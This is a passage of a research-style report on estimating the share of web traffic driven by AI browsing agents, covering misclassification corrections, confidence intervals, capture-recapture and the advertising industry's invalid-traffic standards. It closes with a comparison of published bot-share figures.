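observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

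Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the website above, this is (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00445 ÷ 0.89, which is 0.5%.

Now suppose a detector flags 2% of sessions. The corrected share depends on its error rates as follows:

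| Sensitivity | Specificity 99.5% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0% |

At a sensitivity of 60%, lowering the specificity from 99.5% to 98% reduces the estimate from 2.5% to zero. At a specificity of 98%, false alarms alone would produce the 2% that was flagged, whatever the sensitivity.

### Impossible results

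The formula returns a negative share when the observed share is below the false-alarm rate. At a specificity of 97% and a sensitivity of 60%, the observed share of 2% above is corrected to −1.8%. The result exceeds 100% when the observed share is higher than the sensitivity. If the detector flags agents and other visitors at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information.

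Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with 0% and one above 100% with 100%, as Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) explain in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. When a negative estimate is replaced with 0%, false alarms could account for every flag, but the site may still have had agents.

A negative result can arise by chance, but it may also mean that the error rates are wrong for this traffic. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that some combinations of sensitivity and specificity cannot produce the observed share, which gives a rough check on published figures. The commercial service that Packer described classed 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors as agents. Its false-alarm rate on those sites can't have been much above 0.2%, so its specificity there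 was at least about 99.8%. But even with a specificity of 99.9%, around half of the visitors it flagged would not have been agents.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

Analysts have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from test data, and Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object to treating the estimates as exact. Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance, which includes this uncertainty:

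variance = [p(1 − p)/n + Se(1 − Se)π²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − π)²/r] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the share of n sessions that the classifier labeled as agent-driven, π is the corrected share, and Se and Sp are the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. The analyst estimated Se from m sessions known to be agent-driven and Sp from r sessions known not to be.

Suppose the detector flags 2% of a million sessions, and its measured sensitivity is 60% (from 200 agent sessions) and its specificity 99% (from 1,000 non-agent sessions). The corrected share is 1.7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 2.7%. Uncertainty about the specificity accounts for 96% of the variance, so recording ten million sessions instead of one million would barely narrow the interval. Testing the detector on 100,000 sessions known to be non-agent would narrow it to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

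The formula works poorly when the corrected share is close to zero. In a 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, 50 of 3,330 people tested positive, and the test had correctly given a negative result for 399 of 401 samples known to be negative. The survey's published range was 2.5% to 4.2% after adjusting for who took part. Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the raw counts and got 0% to 1.8%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the probability distribution for these data has a second peak at zero, which simple approximations can miss. Testing more known negatives helps a good deal. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) uses a larger set, in which 3,308 of 3,324 known negatives tested negative, and with those counts even the variance formula gives about 0.6% to 1.8%.

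Flor and colleagues compared methods on about a million simulated data sets. The traditional intervals missed the true value too often, while a Bayesian interval and a newer method by Lang and Reiczigel performed well. The Bayesian method considers only values between 0 and 1 for the share, sensitivity and specificity, so its interval can't extend below zero. It weights every combination of these values by how well it fits the survey and the test data.

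Another option is the bootstrap, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used to correct an AI classifier that judged whether two peer-review comments were similar. The researchers resampled their data 10,000 times, drew new error rates each time, applied the correction and took the middle 95% of the results. They resampled whole papers rather than single pairs of comments because pairs from the same paper are related. A web analyst should also resample whole sites or clients, since one unusual scraper can cause a thousand false positives.

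A perfect test score also leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no errors on a test set that included about 109 human sessions. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%, several times the share of agents on many sites. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent human sessions without an error.

### Obtaining the error rates

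To measure sensitivity, an analyst can send known agents to a site and count how many the detector flags. Wang and colleagues gave each visitor a separate copy of their test site, with a random ten-character code in its address, so they knew who had made each visit. Such test visits tend to overstate sensitivity because they leave out agents the analyst doesn't know about, including those built to avoid detection. The instructions given to the agents can also change the result. For example, Claude for Chrome switched to keystrokes when the researchers told it not to paste.

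The measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of seeded agents. Suppose a detector catches 95% of agents in data centres and 40% of those on users' devices. Seeding equal numbers of each would give a sensitivity of 67.5%. If 85% of real agent traffic came from users' devices, as in HUMAN Security's data for April to July 2026, the sensitivity on real traffic would be 48%. An analyst can reweight the results to match the real mix, but the estimate of that mix comes from another detector, which also misses some kinds of agents.

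To estimate specificity, the analyst can record volunteers' web activity. A volunteer panel, such as Wang and colleagues' students, probably includes too few people with old phones, screen readers or unusual privacy settings, so it makes false alarms look rarer than they are. It also contains no conventional bots, which a detector can mistake for agents. Suppose 56% of a site's visitors are people and 44% are conventional bots, and the detector flags 0.1% of the people and 1% of the bots. The overall false-alarm rate is then about 0.5%, five times the rate for people alone.

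Challenges such as CAPTCHAs can label far more visitors, but less reliably. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome passed every challenge when running Sonnet 4.5, and Google's reCAPTCHA v3 let conventional automation tools through. If an analyst treats everyone who passes as human, an agent that passes and is correctly flagged by the detector counts as a false alarm, which makes the estimated specificity too low. People who give up on a challenge can be counted as bots that the detector missed, which lowers the estimated sensitivity. Many sites also challenge only visitors who already seem suspicious, so the labeled visitors don't represent the rest well.

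Hand-checking a random sample avoids that last problem, but the reviewer sees much the same evidence as the detector and may miss the same agents. The work is also slow because agents are rare. Checking only flagged sessions is quicker, and on the site with 1,445 flags it would show that about 450 were agents, but it wouldn't reveal the 50 that the detector missed. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, describes the same limitation in medicine, where doctors usually confirm only positive results. The 50 missed agents are spread among 98,555 unflagged sessions, so a reviewer would have to check about 20,000 of those sessions to find ten agents. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser still recommend checking both flagged and unflagged accounts, with separate samples for different languages or topics.

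### When error rates change

The correction works only if the error rates from the test also hold for the traffic being measured, and they often differ between settings. Botometer ranked a random bot above a random human 93% of the time when the humans were American politicians, but only about 77% of the time when they were German ones. Its scores also changed from day to day. Over three months, 27% of the bots in one group were above the cutoff on some days and below it on others.

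When Gelman and Carpenter allowed the antibody test's error rates to vary between studies, the interval for Santa Clara widened to between 0% and 16%, mainly because only three studies had measured sensitivity. When they added the assumption that the rates vary little, it narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%. A detector's error rates probably vary more between websites than an antibody test's do between studies. A behavioural detector can examine plenty of typing on a travel site with long forms, but may have only a few scrolls to examine on a news article.

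Changes in a detector's accuracy can hide a trend in agents' share of activity. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of disease surveillance, applies the correction week by week and notes that it is unbiased only if the test's characteristics stay constant. Developers can deliberately change a detector's sensitivity to their agents, for example by making the agents move the mouse in curved paths. Suppose a detector's specificity stays at 99% while its sensitivity drops from 60% to 40%, and agents' true share grows from 1.7% to 2.6%. The detector flags about 2% of sessions both times, so an analyst who still assumes 60% sensitivity would report no growth. Monthly seeded visits with current versions of known agents would reveal the drop for those agents, but not for agents that the analyst can't obtain.

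### Bounds

If the error rates are too uncertain, an analyst can publish a floor and a ceiling instead. The floor is the count of verified browsing agents. The ceiling is everything the analyst can't show to be human, and it can exclude verified crawlers and other software known not to be agents.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions come from verified agents, 44,000 from other identified bots and 20,000 from confirmed humans. The remaining 35,900 are unresolved, so agents account for between 0.1% and 36% of sessions. The range is wide because it is hard to prove that a visitor is human. Passing a challenge isn't enough, and even a payment confirmed by fingerprint shows only that a person was present at that moment.

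Weak assumptions about the detector can narrow the range considerably. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates when no validation data exist. Suppose a detector flags 2% of sessions, and its sensitivity is at least 30% and its specificity at least 99%. The true share is then between 1.0% and 6.7%. It is 1.0% if the detector catches every agent and has 99% specificity, and 6.7% if the detector raises no false alarms and has 30% sensitivity.

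### Capture–recapture

Two detectors together can give an estimate of how many agents both of them missed. The method comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose detector A finds 300 agent sessions, detector B finds 200, and 120 appear on both lists. B found 120 of A's 300, or 40%. If B also finds 40% of all agents, its 200 sessions imply a total of 500:

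total = (number found by A × number found by B) ÷ number found by both

The two lists contain 380 different sessions, so both detectors missed 120. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also gives Chapman's version, which reduces bias in small samples. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which here gives 499.

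*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four conditions for the method: a clearly defined population, reliable matching of cases between the lists, independent lists, and an equal chance for every case to appear on each list. The first two are easy to meet if both detectors label the same log. The other two rarely hold, because some agents are easier than others for any detector to catch.

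Suppose a site has 1,000 agent sessions, half from conspicuous agents and half from agents that behave much like people. Each detector catches 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Each then finds 450 sessions, 325 of which are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of 623. The estimate is too low because a session caught by one detector is more likely to come from a conspicuous agent, and so more likely to be caught by the other, even though the detectors work separately. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) notes that this bias disappears if the chance of being caught varies between agents for only one of the lists. For example, if B caught 45% of both kinds of agent, the formula would give the correct total.

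Dependence can also cause an overcount. If A specialised in the first kind of agent and B in the second, with the same 80% and 10% rates, the lists would share only 80 sessions and the estimate would exceed 2,500. Undercounting is more likely with general-purpose detectors that look for similar signs. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that assessing the dependence between two sources requires at least a third source.

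*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the assumption of independence with a limit on the odds ratio, which is the odds that B finds an agent that A found, divided by the odds that B finds one that A missed. Independent detectors have a ratio of 1. In the first example, a ratio between 1 and 4 would mean that both detectors missed between 120 and 480 sessions, giving a total of 500 to 860. The analyst has to choose the limit, and 4 would be too low in the example with conspicuous and humanlike agents, where the ratio is almost 9.

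False alarms cause a much larger error in the other direction. Suppose the two detectors, which found 300 and 200 of the 500 agents, also each flag 1% of the site's other 99,500 sessions, independently of each other. Their lists grow to 1,295 and 1,195 sessions, but the overlap rises only from 120 to about 130. The formula then gives nearly 12,000 agents instead of 500. Analysts therefore need to check the flagged sessions before using the formula, or estimate what proportion are agents and adjust for it, as *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) does for medical records.

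Doerfler and colleagues make the two lists independent by using a random sample as the second. They apply this to breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta, where reviewers examined the records of 200 randomly chosen patients to supplement the hospitals' reports. On a website, reviewers could check a random 5,000 of 100,000 sessions. If the detector had found 300 confirmed agents and the reviewers found 10 that it had missed, the estimate would be 300 + 10 ÷ 0.05, or 500, with a 95% interval of roughly 380 to 620. The total would still omit any agent that looks human to the reviewers.

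## How the advertising industry filters non-human traffic

Online advertisers usually pay for impressions, meaning displays of an ad, or for clicks. Software can generate both. If a measurement company mistakes a bot for a person, the advertiser pays for an ad nobody saw, and if it mistakes a person for a bot, the publisher loses income. Sellers often count the impressions they are paid for, which gives them a reason to filter lightly, and even honest companies can filter differently and disagree about the bill. The industry therefore has common rules for removing automated traffic from its counts, and outside auditors check that measurement companies follow them.

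### Who writes and checks the rules

The Media Rating Council (MRC), a non-profit association established in 1963, writes the American rules. Its members include media companies, advertisers, advertising agencies and trade associations (IAB and MRC, *Attention Measurement Guidelines*, 2025). The MRC sets minimum standards and relies on independent audits to decide whether a service meets them (Rijo, *Explaining Media Rating Council*, 2026). Accounting firms conduct the audits. For example, Advanced Television reports that an independent firm engaged by the MRC audited the measurement company Zefr before the MRC accredited Zefr's counts of viewable ads on YouTube.

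The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) is the trade association for online advertising. Its affiliate, the IAB Tech Lab, develops technical standards and owns the industry's list of known bots and crawlers, which an auditing body, the Alliance for Audited Media, maintains. The Trustworthy Accountability Group keeps a list of data-centre addresses.

Verification companies such as DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security apply the rules. Advertisers and publishers hire them to check how many impressions were valid. The companies usually do this with a small piece of code that loads with the ad or the page.

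The main rules on automated traffic are in the Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020). The working group that helped write it included companies that must follow the rules, such as DoubleVerify, IAS, HUMAN Security (then called White Ops), Google and Facebook, and some of their largest customers, such as Procter & Gamble and General Motors.

### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

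The MRC defines invalid traffic as activity that is too poor in quality or too incomplete to count, or that is not legitimate for some other reason. Bots are only one source. Workers at a click farm are people, but their clicks are invalid. An ad hidden underneath another ad is invalid even if a person opened the page. The MRC divides invalid traffic into two categories:

| | General (GIVT) | Sophisticated (SIVT) |
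| --- | --- | --- |
| How companies find it | Lists and standard checks | Advanced analytics, several sources of evidence, human review |
| Automated examples | Known crawlers, non-browser user-agent strings, headless browsers | Bots posing as people, infected devices, custom automation tools |
| Other examples | Ads of 0×0 or 1×1 pixels | Click farms, stacked ads, forced clicks |
| Who must filter it | Every audited company | Companies that report audiences by demographic group, or seek SIVT accreditation |

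The categories reflect how hard the traffic is to detect, not its purpose. A scraper that imitates a person well enough to get past the lists is SIVT. If the industry later adds it to a list, it becomes GIVT, and the MRC expects such changes over time. When both kinds of check catch the same impression, companies should count it as GIVT where possible.

### The required checks

Every audited company must compare user-agent strings with a list of known bots. It can use its own list instead of the IAB's if it shows auditors that its list works at least as well. The company must also keep a list of exceptions to avoid false matches. For instance, a search for "bot" would wrongly flag people using Cubot phones. Clients that request robots.txt also need further review.

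Companies must also filter by IP address, removing at least the invalid traffic from the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The rule covers only addresses that have consistently been a source of invalid traffic. Companies can't remove everything from those networks, because some employers route their staff's browsing through a data centre and some people browse from a virtual machine in one.

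Activity-based checks look for behaviour implausible for a person, such as clicks that come too fast, repeat too often or arrive at regular intervals. They also look for missing or contradictory browser details. Another check flags impressions from devices that apparently can't display images.

The MRC describes SIVT methods only in outline, so that fraudsters can't use its document as a guide. Companies may combine evidence from several campaigns, set traps for bots, or use fingerprints and behavioural signals like those described earlier. If they use machine learning, they must test each model on data they didn't train it on. Their employees must also review difficult cases and use the results to update the model several times a year. To be accredited for SIVT detection, a company must cover every category that applies to its measurements.

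Companies can filter traffic before or after an ad appears. Refusing to serve the ad avoids wasting it on a bot, but the bot's operator can then see that it was detected and try variations until one gets through. The MRC therefore allows filtering in advance but always requires checks afterwards. Some SIVT takes longer to find, and companies have up to 14 days after a campaign ends to adjust its totals.

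Privacy protections have weakened some of these checks. *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024), written on behalf of the MRC, warns that hidden IP addresses and shortened user-agent strings can impair bot lists, data-centre filters and analysis of a single user's activity. Companies must now review this risk at least once a year. Bots can also withhold this information, so companies that filter SIVT should try to distinguish browsers that do so for privacy from those that do so to avoid detection.

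### From gross to net

Suppose a hotel chain runs a campaign that produces 100,000 impressions. The verification company receives too little information to judge 10,000 of them. It identifies 6,000 of the rest as GIVT and 3,000 as SIVT.

| | Impressions |
| --- | --- |
| Gross | 100,000 |
| Unknown | 10,000 |
| Judged | 90,000 |
| GIVT removed | 6,000 |
| Net | 84,000 |
| SIVT removed | 3,000 |
| Total Net | 81,000 |

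The company reports a decision rate of 90%, which is the number of judged impressions divided by the number it set out to measure. It leaves the unknown impressions out of the invalid rate, so that rate is 9,000 ÷ 90,000, or 10%. The true proportion of invalid impressions in the whole campaign could be from 9%, if all the unknown impressions were valid, to 19%, if none were. Under the 2024 updates, the company must also break down its decision rate by source and reason, and separate the impressions it couldn't judge because of privacy restrictions.

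A company that filters only GIVT would be left with 84,000, which still includes the 3,000 sophisticated cases. Even the final total may include undetected bots, so the MRC forbids companies to label filtered traffic "human". It notes that the SIVT rules include no technique for verifying that a person is present, and that some human activity is invalid.

Companies must tell ad buyers how much general invalid traffic (GIVT) they removed, but they report sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) only as a campaign total, because finer detail could help fraudsters work out the detection method. If they blocked traffic before it entered the gross count, they must estimate the effect and disclose it when it is material. Companies that check only a sample of impressions must publish standard errors. If they discover a new type of invalid traffic, they must re-examine at least the previous 14 days where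 they have the data, and tell customers about any material error.

### An agent's path through the rules

Most AI-driven traffic never enters these totals. An impression counts only once the ad has loaded and begun to render, and training crawlers and AI fetchers that run no scripts normally load no ads. The MRC tells companies to leave non-rendered impressions out of the gross count, so they don't count as invalid either. A news site could serve a million pages to such a crawler in a week without changing its gross impressions or its invalid rate.

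Some AI traffic reaches the ad auction. A loading page can send bid requests, which invite advertisers to bid for its ad space. *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026) reports that HUMAN Security sees tens of millions of AI-associated bid requests a week and filters all of them as general invalid traffic (GIVT). If HUMAN filters a request before the ad space is sold, no ad appears, so there is no impression to count.

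A browsing agent runs the page's scripts, so ads can load and render for it. If it declares itself, as ChatGPT Agent does with its signature, the verifier can classify it as GIVT. Some undeclared agents would also fail the routine checks. The MRC gives headless browsers as an example of GIVT, which would cover the agents described earlier that identify their browser as HeadlessChrome. An agent in a cloud company's data centre may fail the address check, but its operator could perhaps appeal to the exception for legitimate browsing from virtual machines, since the 2020 text doesn't specify that a person must do the browsing.

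Agentic browsers on people's own computers are the hardest to classify, since they will usually pass the GIVT checks. The SIVT definition includes automated browsing on a device that people also use, but the MRC's examples are infected or hijacked machines and automation that someone is paid to run. A customer who asks Comet to compare hotels fits neither example. If the verifier doesn't detect the agent, the agent's impressions stay in the Total Net count.

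The MRC has a rule for sources that produce both valid and invalid traffic, but designed it with compromised machines in mind. Companies must remove the invalid traffic and try to preserve the rest. They may keep or remove all of a machine's traffic based on the proportion that is invalid, if they have evidence for the cut-off. In the earlier example of a 20-minute visit to a travel site, the agent opened 12 of the 40 pages. With three ads on each page, the visit produced 120 impressions, 36 of them (30%) while the agent had control. A company that excluded only machines with mostly invalid activity would keep all 120 impressions, while one with a 25% cut-off would remove them all. Only a company that detected the handover could remove just the agent's 36 impressions.

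The final report would not show these differences. Suppose agents caused 1,500 of the 90,000 judged impressions in the hotel chain's campaign, and the verifier recognised 500 as declared agents, caught 300 as SIVT and passed 700 as valid. Agents' share of judged impressions is then 1.7%, but nobody could work that out from the report, which shows only 6,000 GIVT, 3,000 SIVT and 81,000 valid impressions.

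### How the verification companies classify agents

Azad and Waters explain that HUMAN Security uses the two existing categories, classifying declared automation, "including every major agentic provider", as general invalid traffic (GIVT) and undeclared or deceptive automation as sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT). One AI company's traffic can fall into both categories if the company declares its crawler but its browser looks like any other browser.

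IAS also reports declared agents, chatbots and fetchers as GIVT, according to a statement in Digiday's autumn 2025 article *When bots look like buyers*. IAS stresses that the label means only that advertisers shouldn't pay for the impressions, not that they are fraudulent. It describes the bots on the IAB's list, including those of AI companies, as legitimate and benign, but says "GIVT is always invalid traffic".

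According to Digiday, neither DoubleVerify nor Integral Ad Science (IAS) reported AI agents separately from other bots in autumn 2025. DoubleVerify (2025) then announced Agent ID Measurement in November, with three classes: declared AI bots, scrapers that disguise themselves, and "automated and agentic AI browsing", which includes sessions in Atlas and Comet. DoubleVerify classifies the disguised scrapers as sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT). It says the product as a whole covers both SIVT and general invalid traffic (GIVT), but does not specify how it classifies agentic browsing.

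DoubleVerify and HUMAN Security publish figures on AI traffic, but neither gives the total needed to calculate agents' share. DoubleVerify says it analyses nearly 2 billion interactions a month with AI agents, a count that includes crawlers, chatbots and malicious bots. HUMAN Security reports tens of millions of "AI-associated" bid requests a week, which is also a broad category, and one page can send out many bid requests. It separately observes hundreds of thousands of agent requests a day on its customers' websites.

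In March 2025 the research firm Adalytics reported that an IAS tool for publishers had labelled 17% of declared bots and 77% of undeclared bots in its sample as valid human traffic. If those results are right, the tool's sensitivity was 83% for declared bots and only 23% for undeclared ones. In some cases the tool had apparently labelled the same page view both valid and invalid. DoubleVerify's *Key Takeaways from DV’s Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report* objects that Adalytics misrepresented how DoubleVerify, IAS and HUMAN Security handle GIVT. The MRC's rules allow companies to remove bots after an ad has appeared, so advertisers may not be billed for ads served to bots. But that alone wouldn't explain why a tool labelled a declared bot as human.

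### Publishers' complaints

A publisher can lose money even when the filter works. Suppose a site has 95,000 human impressions and 5,000 from known bots, an invalid rate of 5%. A new AI scraper that loads ads then adds 15,000 impressions. The invalid rate rises to 17%, although the site has the same number of human readers and advertisers still pay for 95,000 impressions. An advertiser who sees only the rate may conclude that the site buys fake traffic.

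Something similar seems to have happened to the online magazine Salon. Justin Wohl, a contractor for Salon and previously its chief revenue officer, told Digiday that a mid-sized buyer had stopped all its advertising there after IAS warned of invalid traffic. Wohl blamed a surge in "agentic visitors". Digiday applies that term mainly to software that fetches pages to answer people's questions, and notes that such visits often produce no page view or ad impression. The visitors IAS flagged at Salon, however, presumably ran at least some of the page's scripts.

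Salon's experience may not be typical. Paul Bannister, chief revenue officer of Raptive, which manages advertising for publishers, said in autumn 2025 that his company had investigated and not found enough such traffic to worry about. He called it "more fear right now than reality". He was speaking well before Muse appeared in HUMAN Security's figures.

The MRC encourages companies to report known crawlers separately if they visit with the publisher's permission to check brand safety, classify content or measure traffic, so that these visits don't count against the site. This is only a partial remedy, because a fetcher that retrieves pages to answer a ChatGPT user's question serves none of those purposes.

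Measurement companies must also have a procedure for legitimate publishers to challenge their exclusion, with a suggested limit of 30 days for a response and resolution. If the two sides still disagree, they can ask the MRC to mediate, but its opinion isn't binding. The required procedure covers the exclusion of publishers, networks and ad exchanges, not of particular user-agent strings, so OpenAI couldn't use it to contest the classification of ChatGPT Agent.

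Publir's *When Ad Exchanges Start Calling Agentic Traffic 'Invalid'* (2026) argues that the categories in the industry's rules can't distinguish a scraper from an agent that compares prices for a shopper. The 2020 standard does treat the two alike, since it classifies visitors by how hard they are to detect. Publir is an advertising technology company with an interest in the outcome.

### Agentic validity

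In July 2026 the Media Rating Council acknowledged that its rules leave open how to distinguish ads that an agent encounters while a person is involved. Its guidance on AI lists this issue, which it calls "agentic validity," as a grey area. Another grey area is the damage to publishers whose traffic appears poor because AI companies scrape their sites. Most of the document covers the AI models that measurement companies use in their own work.

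The MRC then expected to complete its new AI standards in phases during 2026 and early 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*, reports that the MRC announced a later timetable on 10 November, with a first draft for public comment due in the first quarter of 2027 and a second by the middle of that year. The topics include "invalid traffic and validity" and the measurement of ads inside AI chatbots. Until the MRC adopts new rules, companies have to classify agents using the 2020 categories.

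The dispute is about whether an agent sent by a prospective buyer can count as part of an ad's audience. DoubleVerify argues that it can. Its chief executive, Mark Zagorski, says in MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic* that engagement with ads increasingly comes from non-human sources. His colleague Gilit Saporta gives the example of asking Comet to find a peach-scented hair product for her son. The agent visits shops and sometimes processes the ads on their pages, whether or not she knows it. MediaPost reports that such an ad may count as a valid impression even though no person saw it. On this view, the agent represents someone who is about to buy, which advertisers can't assume about most human readers.

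By contrast, Google's definition suggests that an agent's ad views are invalid. Bjorke (2025), in *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic*, describes invalid traffic as ad activity that "doesn't come from a real person with genuine interest". Saporta is genuinely interested in the hair product, but she isn't the one looking at the ad. Azad and Waters add that AI tools often produce no meaningful engagement or later purchases on the sites they visit.

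Counting agents would also change what advertisers pay for. On the invented booking site described earlier, people opened three pages per visit and agents opened ten. With three ads on each page, a person would produce 9 impressions and an agent 30, so reaching the same customer through an agent would cost more than three times as much. Saporta says that agents also sometimes click in the wrong place or get stuck during a purchase, which distorts click and impression counts. A dishonest publisher could also send agents to "shop" on its own pages. A signature would show which company runs the agent, but not whether a real customer sent it.

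Whether advertisers should pay the normal price for ads shown to agents depends largely on whether those ads affect what agents choose. An agent that works from screenshots may take in the text of a banner, while one that reads the page's underlying structure may skip it. An ad that announces a discount could plausibly change an agent's recommendation. An ad meant to make people remember a brand does little when it is shown to software that doesn't retain the page after the task ends. Researchers could test for an effect by giving agents the same shopping task on two copies of a page, one with the ad and one without. Neither side cites such a test, and without one the case for charging the normal price looks weak.

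The MRC could also require companies to report agents separately without ruling on their value. Its standards contain two precedents. Companies must separate ads that reload automatically, but not remove them, if there are enough of them to matter. People who look at ads to earn rewards count as valid if the programme is disclosed and doesn't aim to manipulate the numbers, and companies should report them separately. A separate line for agents would let each advertiser decide whether to pay for agent traffic, and it would give researchers a count they can't currently get.

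### Usage counts in scholarly publishing

Scholarly publishing has faced a similar question. Publishers follow a Code of Practice from the organisation COUNTER when they report usage of their journals and databases to libraries. The code previously told them not to count use by AI, according to NISO's *COUNTER Consultation on New Guidelines for AI Usage Tracking* (2026). COUNTER has since drafted guidelines for tracking AI use, mainly for AI tools on the publishers' own platforms, and took comments until 23 February 2026. COUNTER attributes the change to the growth of agentic activity, such as researchers' use of AI to mine texts and data.

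The same agent visit could reasonably count as use for a library and as invalid traffic for an advertiser, because the two have different reasons to count. A library wants to know whether its researchers benefit from a subscription, and they may benefit when an agent searches a thousand articles for them. An advertiser wants to reach the person using the agent, who may never see the page.

### The IAB Tech Lab's guidance on bots

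In May 2026 the IAB Tech Lab published draft guidance on managing bots, including AI crawlers and agents, and took comments until 26 June, according to TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases Guidance for Managing AI Crawlers and Bots*. The guidance leaves website owners to decide which bots to admit. In AdExchanger's *How Much Are Bots Costing You?*, Hillary Slattery, a senior director at the Tech Lab, says owners should at least know which bots visit, how often, and how much serving them costs. She warns against blocking all bots because some crawlers check which companies have the right to sell a site's ad space, and sites that block these crawlers eventually lose advertisers.

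Slattery recommends asking the site's content delivery network for a report, since these companies usually don't produce one unless a customer requests it. Such a report is useful for measurement because it would include the crawlers and fetchers that take pages without loading ads. AdExchanger also compares how many pages a company's crawlers take for each visitor it sends back. Claude's crawlers took about 8,800 pages per visitor in April, compared with 1.5 for the search engine DuckDuckGo. These ratios help a publisher judge what it gets in return for its content, but they don't measure the share of traffic that comes from AI or from agents specifically.

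IAB Australia has used the Tech Lab's work to recommend rules for each type of bot. PPC Land's *IAB Australia forces every crawler into one of four verdicts* reports that IAB Australia advises publishers to restrict live AI agents on ad-funded pages and brands to allow them on product pages. Cloudflare's new default for ad-funded pages has a similar effect. If many publishers follow this advice, verification companies will record fewer agents even if people use them more, because most agent activity will be on pages without ads.

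### The standards as a measuring tool

Under the MRC's standards, an auditor examines the method, the company reports totals before and after each filter, and traffic it can't classify goes into a separate category. Most published bot statistics lack these features. In particular, website owners and content delivery networks could report a decision rate, the share of traffic they were able to classify. A network that reported "57% automated, 33% not automated, 10% undetermined" would show the uncertainty better than one that sorted every request into two groups.

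Auditors check that a company follows the standard and has evidence for its methods, but the standard doesn't require a separate error rate for agents. The MRC generally treats an error as material once it reaches 5% of reported activity, although it also asks for controls that catch smaller errors. In Packer's data, agents made up 0.2% of visitors. If their share of impressions were similar, a company could misclassify every agent impression and remain far below the threshold. Critics have also questioned whether the MRC enforces its rules consistently, including the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, which raised the issue about the MRC's auction standards, according to PPC Land's *Check My Ads challenges auction transparency standards*.

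An invalid-traffic rate cannot be converted into agents' share of web activity. The rate covers only pages with both ads and a verification company's code, which excludes many of the shops, government services and business tools where agents might work. It counts impressions, so a page with ten ads counts ten times as much as a page with one. It also includes click farms and hidden ads but excludes most crawlers. Even within advertising, Azad and Waters caution against a single overall figure, because invalid click rates vary widely between advertisers and channels.

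Trends in the invalid rate are just as hard to interpret. DoubleVerify's count of GIVT rose by 86% year on year in the second half of 2024 and passed 2 billion ad requests a month. The company attributed the increase mainly to AI crawlers and scrapers, and it came before most of today's browsing agents existed. If an agent begins to declare itself, its traffic could move from SIVT to GIVT, or raise the invalid rate if it was previously counted as valid.

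## Comparing published estimates and generalising to the whole web

Most published estimates of automated traffic come from companies that sell bot protection or bot analytics. Besides the figures from Cloudflare, 51Degrees, HUMAN Security and Packer described earlier, two more cover large numbers of websites. The *Bad Bot Report* (2026) from Thales, the French technology group that owns the website security company Imperva, puts bots at 53% of the traffic Thales observed in 2025. *The Agentic Web Index*, a continuously updated page from the bot analytics company Known Agents, puts bots at 35% of visits to more than 5,000 websites.

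| Source | Numerator | Denominator | Unit | Observation point | Period | What the company sells | Agents counted separately? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare | Automated, 57.5% | All traffic | HTML requests | Content delivery network | Early June 2026 | Bot management, paid crawling | No |
| Cloudflare | Automated, about 35% | All traffic | All requests | Content delivery network | June 2026 | Bot management, paid crawling | No |
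| Thales | Automated, 53% | All traffic | Apparently requests, including those to data interfaces | Website-security product | 2025 | Bot protection | No |
| Known Agents | Automated, 35% | All traffic | Visits | Customers' websites | Latest 90 days | Bot analytics | Has a class but lists no share |
| 51Degrees, in Benjamin | AI companies' bots, 13% | All traffic | Sessions | Websites with over 3 billion visits | Year to May 2026 | Device detection | No |
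| HUMAN Security | Agents, 1.7% | AI-driven traffic | "Interactions" | Bot-defence product | December 2025 | Bot defence, agent controls | Yes |
| Packer | Agents, 0.2% | All visitors whose browsers run scripts | Visitors | Detection script | 30 days to late November 2026 | Bot and agent detection | Yes |

Only HUMAN Security and Packer give a figure for browsing agents, and only Packer gives it as a share of all visitors. He writes that, to his knowledge, nobody else had published such a share.

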